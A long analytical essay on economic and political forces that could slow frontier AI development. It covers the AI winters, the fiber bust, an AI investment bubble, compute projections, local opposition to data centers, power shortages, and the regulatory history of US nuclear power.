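In the United States, the military was the main backer of AI research, and Congress had begun to demand that military research serve military needs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $15 million over five years on programs to understand speech. In 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University called Harpy recognized sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, roughly what DARPA had asked for. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-up program, and did not return to speech on a comparable scale until the 1980s. Researchers at IBM and Bell Labs kept working on speech recognition with company money and developed the statistical methods that later dominated the field.

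The second collapse began in industry. During the early 1980s companies bought *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules taken from human specialists. One at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation checked customers' orders and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Many of these systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, AI researchers' favorite programming language. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. According to Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), a market worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Expert systems were also hard to maintain, because every change in the business required new rules that might conflict with old ones.

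Governments then lost patience too. In 1983, DARPA had planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing program, but new managers cut the program's AI work sharply from 1987. In 1992, Japan closed its Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers for AI, after spending about $400 million over ten years. AI's funding and reputation recovered slowly during the 1990s, and for years many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in grant applications.

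Much of the science behind today's models nevertheless comes from these winters. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 and kept working on neural networks there after Lighthill's report came out the next year. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the procedure developers still use to adjust a network's numbers during training. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten digits, and banks later used successors to that network to read checks.

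The AI winters did little harm to the science because researchers needed only a salary and a computer. Computers kept getting cheaper regardless of what happened to AI, since offices, banks and people who played video games were paying for better chips. AI companies now buy so many of the most advanced processors that an AI bust would also reduce the money for designing the next ones. In another winter, people with new ideas could probably keep working about as well as before, but companies wouldn't be able to keep training ever larger models.

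In the 1970s and 1980s, customers and governments gave up on AI largely because the programs didn't do what their makers had promised. Today's models already write software that companies pay for, and a bust could come simply because AI developers had built too much.

### Unused fiber and research in hard times

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, expecting internet traffic to double every few months, but it doubled about once a year. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with $107 billion of assets, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Carriers roughly halved their capital spending in the United States between 2000 and 2003, and more than 90% of the fiber in the ground was unused.

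Internet traffic kept growing, though, and the fiber was still there. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. New owners could sell capacity cheaply because they didn't have to earn back what the builders had spent, and this helped make online video affordable a few years later. Investors in the original companies lost nearly everything, but the crash only delayed new construction by perhaps a few years, at a time when more fiber wasn't yet needed.

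AI chips are less useful to a later owner than fiber. A cable laid in 1999 can carry far more data today if its owner replaces the equipment at each end, but a chip can't be upgraded, and Hepp notes that faster models displace AI chips every two or three years. Google estimates the useful life of its servers at six years and of its data centers at seven to 40 years. Fitzgerald reports that about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. So roughly a third of the money went to assets that a later owner could use, as the telecom companies' successors used fiber. The building and its power connection may be worth a lot to anyone who can afford new chips.

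Companies tend to cut research in recessions, although in principle a recession is a good time for it, because engineers and machines have less to do and moving them to long-term projects sacrifices fewer sales. Gadi Barlevy, in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), suggests that companies want to launch new products when profits are high, since competitors will soon copy them. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that difficulty borrowing is another reason in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), a study of about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. Firms that could borrow easily devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times, while firms that couldn't borrow devoted a smaller share.

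Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas's *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (2014) examines the effect of lost credit in a much deeper slump. It compares companies in American counties where many banks failed with companies in counties where few did. Where banks were in trouble, companies afterwards produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The declines were greatest in industries that need a lot of capital. But many of the companies that did the most research were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital, so innovation in the country as a whole held up fairly well.

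Alexander Field goes further, arguing in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that the 1930s were that decade. He calculates that the amount American businesses produced from the same labor and capital grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, against 2.0% in the 1920s. He points to new highways, which made trucking efficient, and to industrial laboratories, where the number of scientists and engineers rose from about 11,000 in 1933 to 28,000 in 1940. Using better data on workers' skills and covering more industries, Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer concluded in 2019 that the 1930s were not the century's fastest decade, though nobody in this debate finds that technology stopped advancing.

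Frontier AI development resembles the businesses that suffered most in Nanda and Nicholas's study, since it needs enormous capital and increasingly borrows it. DuPont could develop nylon during the Depression because the work took only a few hundred people and the company could fund it from its own profits. Google can very nearly fund its AI development that way, but a neocloud whose bonds yield 15% cannot.

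### The case for a bubble and the case for a shortage

The argument that AI is a bubble starts from a gap between spending and income. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that providers will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion from it in that time. Potential customers are also adopting AI slowly. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appears small. If firms take a decade or two to reorganize around AI, as one founder quoted by Mills expects, many of today's chips will be scrapped before the demand arrives.

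However, the companies selling computing can't keep up with their orders. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's cloud business and more than doubled at Google's. Microsoft's finance chief said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The company cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were delivering late. Revenue has also grown faster than most skeptics expected. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times its level at the end of 2025.

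Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's borrowing to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of this. Investors supplied the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

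This is good evidence that lenders trusted Anthropic in early 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a downturn. About 87% of the money relied on Broadcom's promise, and Hepp points out that Broadcom itself depends on AI chip sales. It would have to pay just as those sales were falling. Epoch AI also wrote in August, before the autumn's trouble.

Excess demand doesn't settle the dispute either, because some of it comes from developers who pay with investors' money. When OpenAI rents chips with money it has raised, the cloud company records a sale, but those sales could stop if OpenAI's next funding round fails. This objection applies much less to Anthropic, which now brings in more cash than it spends. The most likely outcome may be between a general bust and a soft landing, with some neoclouds failing, OpenAI having to spend less and the richest companies continuing to build.

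A bust on its own might do only modest damage to the wider economy. Furman, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, estimates that the build-out has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Including the rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6%. In the model, losing both would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that a forecasting firm takes a similar view, as long as demand for AI services holds up. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects, so the damage could be greater. If his estimates are roughly right, though, businesses outside the technology industry would still have money to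 spend on AI, and developers would keep most of their customers.

### If capital spending fell by half

If investors lost confidence and capital spending fell in 2027 to half its 2026 level and stayed there for two years, it would still be at about the 2025 level, which was a record at the time. The effect on installed compute would depend on how much companies had already bought and how fast chips improved.

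Suppose companies install 100 units of compute during 2026, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. By Hepp's figures, spending in 2025 was about half that of 2026, so it bought 50/1.4, or about 36 units. By Fitzgerald's, spending in 2024 was about a third that of 2026, so it bought about 17 units. Ignoring older machines, installed compute at the end of 2026 is then 153 units. None of it reaches Google's six-year limit before 2030, so none has to be subtracted during the two years.

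With spending halved, companies add 0.5 × 140 = 70 units in 2027 and 0.5 × 196 = 98 in 2028. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be a rise of about 37%. The table's top row repeats that rise in 2028.

| Capital spending in 2027 and 2028 | Installed compute, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 37% a year | 345 | 713 | 116% |
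| Stays at the 2026 level | 293 | 489 | 79% |
| Halves, with chips and buildings cut equally | 223 | 321 | 45% |
| Halves, with the whole cut falling on chips | 185 | 230 | 23% |

When companies cut spending on chips and buildings equally, installed compute still more than doubles in two years. By then it is at 45% of what it would have been if spending had kept rising, or about thirteen months behind. Its exponential growth rate is roughly half the trend rate. In the earlier illustration, a similar halving delayed a month-long time horizon by three to nine and a half months.

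The last row assumes that companies finish every planned building and cut only their spending on chips, with servers and networking making up 65% of the budget, as at Google. That seems unlikely, because a building earns nothing until it has chips in it. Companies would more likely put off new buildings and keep filling the ones they have, which would make the cut smaller in the first year but slow the recovery. Chip prices would probably fall too, so each remaining dollar would buy more than the table assumes.

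Halving the budget that fast would also be difficult. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. It could renegotiate some of these, but its suppliers would want compensation.

The cut would also affect some developers more than others. OpenAI rents most of its compute and needs new investors, so it would probably lose more than half of its planned growth. Google told shareholders in October that it expected to increase capital spending "significantly" in 2027, and its shares fell almost 13% the next day. If shareholders keep reacting this way, they may eventually force Google to spend less. Until they do, a shortage of money could change which company has the best model without slowing frontier progress much.

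## Local opposition to data centers and shortages of power

Even a well-funded AI developer needs buildings for its chips and electricity to run them. Both depend on people who otherwise have little to do with AI, such as county commissioners, utility engineers and state environmental officials. In 2026 voters pressed many of these officials to refuse, and hundreds of towns and counties and at least three states suspended some of the approvals that data centers need.

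### Land, permits and a grid connection

A project usually begins when a developer buys a site or an option to buy it, often through a shell company that hides who will use it. If the site is farmland, the county board or city council normally has to rezone it after a public hearing. Local officials have the most power at this step, because they can refuse a rezoning for almost any reason but have much less freedom to refuse a building permit for a project that already meets the rules. A moratorium lets them delay even those projects, usually for 6 to 12 months, while they study the effects and write permanent rules (Bommarito, 2026, *Moratorium Nation*).

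States control most of the environmental permits. In Texas, for example, one commission issues both the stormwater permits for construction sites and the air-pollution permits that a data center needs if it burns gas or diesel.

The developer also has to ask a utility for power. The utility or the regional grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and the developer may have to wait for new ones. FXStreet (2026) reports that in June federal regulators issued a preliminary finding that the six regional grid operators' rules for connecting large users (above 50 megawatts) were unreasonable. An earlier federal proposal would make such users pay the whole cost of the grid upgrades they need.

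A data center can take more than four years from buying the land to opening the building, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers and chips. They think a project is past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of land, power and permits, and preferably all three.

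Ordinary permit procedures held up Project Jupiter at several of these steps. Oracle plans to use the $165 billion campus in New Mexico to supply computing for OpenAI, and the developers wanted to run it on two private gas plants. They applied for permits that would keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a stricter review, but state officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision. Oracle gave up on the gas turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells, which pollute far less. But the fuel cells also need gas, and the state's land office had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline's route, and SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from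 2027 to 2029.

### Objections and moratoriums

Opponents mostly object to a data center's local effects. A draft law in Memphis lists heavy demand for electricity and water, noise, vibration, traffic, lighting and air pollution. Many residents also expect their power bills to rise. Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* adds objections to tax breaks, the small number of permanent jobs, and secrecy. Developers have used project code names and nondisclosure agreements, and people who learn late who is behind a project tend to distrust what they hear about it afterwards.

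Companies can pay to address some local concerns, but this doesn't always win people over. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a project in Springfield, Illinois, with a closed-loop cooling system, which reuses its water. The developer had also agreed to pay for the grid upgrades and the full cost of its electricity. Local people commenting online still worried about water and their bills.

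Local moratoriums on data centers were rare until 2026. Local governments passed 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to Bommarito's data, which is charted in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). Davis and Olson put the total at more than 300 by the end of October. Other counts are higher, partly because they include more kinds of rule. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* cites a Heatmap review that found more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states. Most local moratoriums are meant to give officials time to write standards, not to ban data centers, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). But hundreds of different sets of rules would still delay developers and raise their costs, and lobbying hundreds of councils is harder than lobbying one legislature.

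On July 14 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which pauses certain environmental permits for the largest data centers. SemiAnalysis estimates that this has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity. Oregon followed in October, stopping air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

Texas matters far more, because it is the largest market in the country. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that had asked to connect to the grid, and paused approvals to power up large new ones. On September 21 he told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centers. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the freeze as soon as the vote was over. His office sent the commission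 a notice on November 13, and the commission was issuing permits again by November 16.

The freeze therefore lasted about eight weeks, and it did not stop all permits during that time. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, notes that an automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month after the order, including permits for 17 data centers that the state later suspended. Since the freeze ended, the commission has approved several projects, including a $24 billion SpaceX data center. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a new, immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections.

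Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. By November 4 voters had decided 47 of them, and in 46 they chose tighter control, either by adopting restrictions or by rejecting a proposal to encourage development. The measures were held where data centers were already contentious, so the results may overstate opposition in other places. A week after the vote, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027, and Boise, Idaho, adopted a new one, although it had no applications for the very large data centers the moratorium covers.

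### How much capacity the moratoriums delay

Cases like Boise's are common, which largely explains why so many moratoriums have delayed so little. In October SemiAnalysis examined each planned data center in the areas with moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the planned data centers totaled about 21 GW, and that three projects totaling about 2.3 GW were likely to be late. The count leaves out the Texas permit freeze. At the pace SemiAnalysis expects for 2027, the US would build 2.3 GW of data centers in about three weeks.

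SemiAnalysis uses software agents to monitor thousands of local, state and utility websites for filings. To decide whether a project is late, it compares the filings with satellite images, which show, for instance, whether the cooling equipment is on the roof yet. For each project in an area with a moratorium, the analysts check whether the moratorium covers the site, whether the developer still needs the paused permit, and whether it will need that permit before the moratorium ends. Most of these projects had legal protection, already held the permit, or wouldn't need it until after the moratorium.

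SemiAnalysis sells its data to technology companies, equipment makers and investors, many of whom have a large financial stake in the boom. It also keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't check the 2.3 GW project by project. But its clients would lose money if it missed delays, and it did warn of delays to Project Jupiter. More seriously, an audit of planned projects can't count those that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The figure has also risen since September, when a similar audit found delays of only 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW.

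Press reports give two SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027, 38 GW and more than 50 GW. The larger one is for the whole world, although Davis and Olson present it as American. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call it global and expect 33.8 GW in the top 20 American states, so the 38 GW is almost certainly the national total, with about 4 GW in the other states. The investor Brad Gerstner doubted the global forecast when it was still 43 GW, and guessed 25 GW instead. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) reply in *Datacenters 2027* that 40 campuses already in advanced construction will alone deliver more than 24 GW that year.

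Two other trackers give much larger figures for projects in trouble. Data Center Watch, which follows local opposition, found that $156 billion of projects were stopped or stalled in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Is AI the new fracking?*. That total includes projects that were only delayed, as well as early-stage proposals, which SemiAnalysis mostly leaves out because many would never have been built anyway. If a developer withdraws from one county and builds in the next, the first project still counts as stopped.

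The figure is even harder to interpret because it is in dollars. SpaceX's Texas project costs about $32 billion per gigawatt of its power plant, while Meta's Louisiana campus reportedly costs just over $50 billion for 5 GW, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Depending on which is more typical, $156 billion could represent about 5 GW or 15 GW. Project Jupiter alone would exceed the 2025 total.

The data firm Sightline Climate covers every cause of delay, including shortages of power and equipment. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's warning that as many as half of the data centers due worldwide in 2026 could be late, because up to 11 GW had been announced without any sign of construction. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that its list consists largely of big public announcements, often by inexperienced developers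 whose dates were never credible. They say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 GW that Sightline counted as under construction in the United States. Sightline's warning still has some basis, since more than a quarter of the 110 projects in its database for 2025 ran late.

SemiAnalysis's audit is probably the better guide to the supply of compute over the next year, since a project with no permits or equipment would not have supplied any in that time. Data Center Watch's figures may be more informative about the years after that, when developers will need sites they don't yet have.

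### Electricity and equipment

Developers would have trouble getting power even without local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Speculation lengthens the queues, because requesting power costs little compared with building. By September, developers in Texas had requested 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considered most of the earlier requests phantom projects. Texas now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and fewer speculative requests are coming in.

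Electrical equipment is scarce too. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years' production of their main lines. A transformer can't leave the factory without its bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through its casing, and suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for some of them. New factories won't help soon. Hitachi's latest American plant, announced in September 2025, should open in 2028. Buyers now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to reserve a place in the queue for on-site power systems, which favors the richest companies. Some American developers have quietly turned to Chinese manufacturers.

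The International Energy Agency expects these shortages to limit growth. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (reported in Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). According to the same article, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and developers won't build all of them.

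This projection is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecasts. If new data centers draw 60% of their capacity on average, the 50 GW due in 2027 would use about 263 terawatt-hours a year, half of the increase the agency projects by 2030. SemiAnalysis also expects 62.2 GW in the United States alone in 2028, which would use another 327 terawatt-hours a year. Either the agency's projection is far too low, or many of these buildings will open late or stand partly idle. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 is more reliable than its forecast for 2028, because the firm can see the 2027 buildings going up, while most of the 2028 capacity hasn't started construction.

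Developers who can't get a grid connection in time increasingly generate their own power. SpaceX's new data center in Texas will have its own gas plant, with 35 turbines producing about 750 megawatts. Building a plant avoids the wait for the grid but requires turbines, a gas supply and an air permit, and Oracle had trouble with all three in New Mexico. It also gives state environmental officials more control over the project, so the September freeze in Texas was more serious than the grid audit that preceded it. Other companies pay a utility to build for them, as Meta does with a dedicated power plant in Louisiana.

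### Building somewhere else

A developer who meets opposition can often build elsewhere. Large companies hold several sites at once and, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, increasingly withdraw a proposal before the council votes, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a formal rejection. They then try a friendlier county, change the design, or look for old industrial land that needs fewer approvals. A data center used for training doesn't have to be near customers, so it can go almost anywhere with enough power.

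Moving a project still takes time, and it gets harder as more places refuse data centers. Morgan Stanley analysts, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote in August, "Capital alone no longer clears a site." They want investors to treat political opposition as a cost, like land or labor. The richest companies can most easily afford that cost, so local opposition may hurt smaller builders more, as the credit squeeze did.

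Building data centers abroad would be of limited help. If SemiAnalysis is right, about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 is in the United States, and other countries would have to build much faster to replace a large part of it. American companies had hoped to build in the Gulf states, but data centers there now face geopolitical trouble, as *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. Europe also has long queues to connect to the grid.

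A delayed data center doesn't always mean less compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that processors and memory could replace data centers and power as the main shortage in 2027–28. If so, chips meant for a delayed site could go to another one, and AI developers might lose very little compute.

A long statewide freeze in Texas would be harder to work around. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply close to 30% of new American capacity in 2028, or about 18 GW. About three-quarters of the capacity due in the leading states in 2027 is already under construction, but the 2028 projects still need many of their permits. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, and if Hinojosa's moratorium lasted until new laws took effect in late summer, developers could lose more than half a year. If half of Texas's 2028 capacity slipped into 2029 as a result, the country would end 2028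 about 9 GW short, which is 15% of that year's planned additions, or roughly two months of construction.

Developers have until Hinojosa takes office in January to get permits, and they may be able to build under whatever conditions the legislature sets. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can meet conditions by paying for a grid upgrade or redesigning a cooling system. For local opposition to slow frontier AI by much more than a couple of months, several large states would probably have to stop issuing permits at the same time, and for years.

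## How regulation and accidents slowed nuclear power and supersonic flight

Local moratoriums have delayed few data centers so far, but American nuclear power stalled for 35 years even though Congress never banned it. Nobody in the United States began building a reactor between 1978 and 2013, while the rest of the economy kept growing. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, regulators kept adding rules until new plants were uneconomical. Economists and engineers still argue about how much of the stall the rules caused.

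Nuclear power is unusually sensitive to construction costs. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) puts construction at 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, whereas fuel can be 70% of the cost of electricity from gas. Doubling the cost of building a reactor therefore makes its electricity much more expensive, even if uranium is cheap.

### The learning curve and its reversal

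Most technologies get cheaper as companies make more of them. Engineers describe this with a *learning curve*:

C = C₁ × x^(−b)

where C is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, x is the total produced so far and b says how fast the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is the learning rate. Time doesn't appear in the formula, so an industry that stops producing also stops learning.

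Suppose an industry has built 32 GW of reactors, its latest plant cost $1,000 per kilowatt, and the cost falls 23% each time the total capacity built doubles. If it builds 8 GW a year, it reaches 64 GW after four years and the cost falls to $770. After ten years the cost is about $620. If orders drop to 1 GW a year, the first doubling takes 32 years, and after ten years the cost is still about $900. If construction stops, the cost stays at $1,000 at best and will probably rise, because experienced welders retire and suppliers turn to other work. High prices then discourage new orders, which keeps costs from falling.

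In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, Lang (2017) calculated how the overnight cost of reactors, meaning construction cost without interest, changed in seven countries as the world's nuclear capacity grew. American costs fell 23% with each doubling of global capacity until 1967, when it was about 32 GW, and then rose 94% with each doubling. Costs in Canada, France, Germany and Japan had been falling faster, by 27–35% per doubling, but they also began to rise a few years later. Lang calculates that if the early rates had continued, reactors in all the countries except India would have cost 5–15% of their actual cost in 2015.

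That projection relies heavily on the earliest plants. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s produced at most a couple of hundred megawatts, so their costs are a poor guide to the costs of later plants five or more times the size. General Electric and Westinghouse also sold about a dozen plants in the mid-1960s at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them, so part of the early decline in costs probably reflected a sales strategy rather than learning. The later rise in costs is easier to establish, because it appears even in studies that leave these plants out.

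### New rules for half-built plants

Costs were already rising before most of the new rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a March 1968 government report that put the increase over the previous year at 15–20%, with wages and materials accounting for about 6 percentage points. But Lang dates each reactor by the start of its construction, and a plant begun in 1968 was often unfinished when regulators started changing the rules in the early 1970s.

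In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that regulators had to review the environmental effects of every new reactor. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some of the new rules filled gaps. Designers hadn't considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault.

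New safety requirements delayed nuclear plants largely because they arrived during construction. When regulators learned of a new way for a reactor to fail, they often applied the remedy to plants already being built. Builders then had to tear out finished work, and redesigning one pipe could mean redesigning everything near it while thousands of workers waited or moved to another job. At Diablo Canyon in California, even a small change to keep two components from touching required a report to the engineers, a drawing and an approval. Each of these changes took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them. A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to other crews or crowded work areas, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work. The shortest construction time rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s.

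*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the construction cost of one standard nuclear plant design into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase between those years. Costs also rose as companies built more plants of each of the four most common American designs, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

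Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. The Institute for Progress presents this as a minimum for whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the containment building made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost. The 30% also excludes some changes in design and working practice that were made partly for safety. The Institute for Progress also cites a 1980 study which found that new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176%. The share due to regulation is therefore uncertain, but it was probably large.

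### Weak demand, high interest and Three Mile Island

American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and regulation was only one reason. Electricity use had been growing about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade, and utilities had ordered plants assuming this would continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell below 3% a year, which adds at most about a third in a decade, so there was no longer demand for the power that many of the reactors on order would have produced.

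Borrowing also became more expensive, and by 1981 utilities were paying more than 15% on new long-term bonds. Interest adds the most to the cost of projects that take a long time to build. Suppose a utility spends at a steady rate during construction and interest compounds continuously until the plant opens. With five years of construction and 5% interest, the interest adds 14% to the overnight cost. Either raising the rate to 12% or extending construction to twelve years increases this to 37%, and doing both increases it to 124%.

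Management also affected the cost and construction time of nuclear plants. In Washington State, the estimated cost of several plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, and the utility defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. Yet Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build, at about $3,100 per kilowatt. St. Lucie 2 had the same national regulator, and the Three Mile Island accident happened during its construction.

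Comparing reactors with coal plants helps separate these causes. Lang notes that American coal plants less than doubled in cost after 1968, while reactors started between 1968 and 1978 became about seven times as expensive. Coal plants faced the same inflation and weak demand, so those can't explain the difference. Interest can't either, because overnight cost excludes it. Rules specific to nuclear power, and companies that coped badly with them, are the most likely explanation for most of the extra cost. Demand and interest rates better explain why utilities canceled so many orders at once.

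In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and reduced innovation. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Cato Institute reports that costs had already risen too, by 190% across the 48 reactors started from 1967 onward and finished before the accident.

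The Three Mile Island accident most affected plants that were under construction. Required changes added an estimated 10% to the labor cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials, according to the Institute for Progress. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers installed materials much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. Touran (2020) attributes only 12% of retrofit costs over the longer run to the accident, with 50% due to other regulation and 38% to improvements the utilities chose to make. Nuclear power was already declining when the accident happened, and the accident made a recovery less likely.

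### France, South Korea and China

If reactors inevitably become more expensive, American rules explain less of nuclear power's slowdown. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) tested whether they do, using data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States and sometimes fell, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

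Koomey and colleagues reply that overnight costs hide the expense of slow construction. They also think the French figures are too low. Lovering and colleagues used a French audit that put the cost of the country's reactors at €73 billion. Adding the engineering and labor costs it excluded, and all the interest, brings the total to €106 billion. Koomey and colleagues say that costs in the same data rose almost everywhere outside South Korea from the 1970s onward.

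The two groups are partly answering different questions. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is a reasonable measure of whether builders are learning, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor has to pay the interest too. The dispute over learning is largely about South Korea, where Lang calculates that costs have fallen 33% per doubling since 1972. The figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody independent has audited them. Still, French costs rose less than American ones even on the higher estimates, so a country can avoid an increase as large as America's.

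France began its main nuclear program in 1974, after the oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate. The state utility ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer, and by 1989 nuclear power supplied 75% of the country's electricity. South Korea imported mature foreign designs, and a single company owned, designed and built the plants. China now builds reactors in four to six years. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows China's nuclear output rising from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, while American output has stayed between 769 and 809 since 2006.

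American rules didn't apply abroad, and other countries kept building reactors, though they have made less progress with new kinds. AI Impacts observes that China's experimental molten-salt reactor is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and that its pebble-bed reactor is based on a German one from 1967. Countries that copied these earlier designs didn't quickly replace the research that the leading countries had given up.

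### The effect of Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared the growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. The 15 democracies each added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year after the accident, while the other countries each added 0 to 0.3 fewer.

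Coal, oil and gas interests may have taken advantage of public fear after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Members of the US Congress who received more fossil-fuel money then voted against nuclear power more often, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it.

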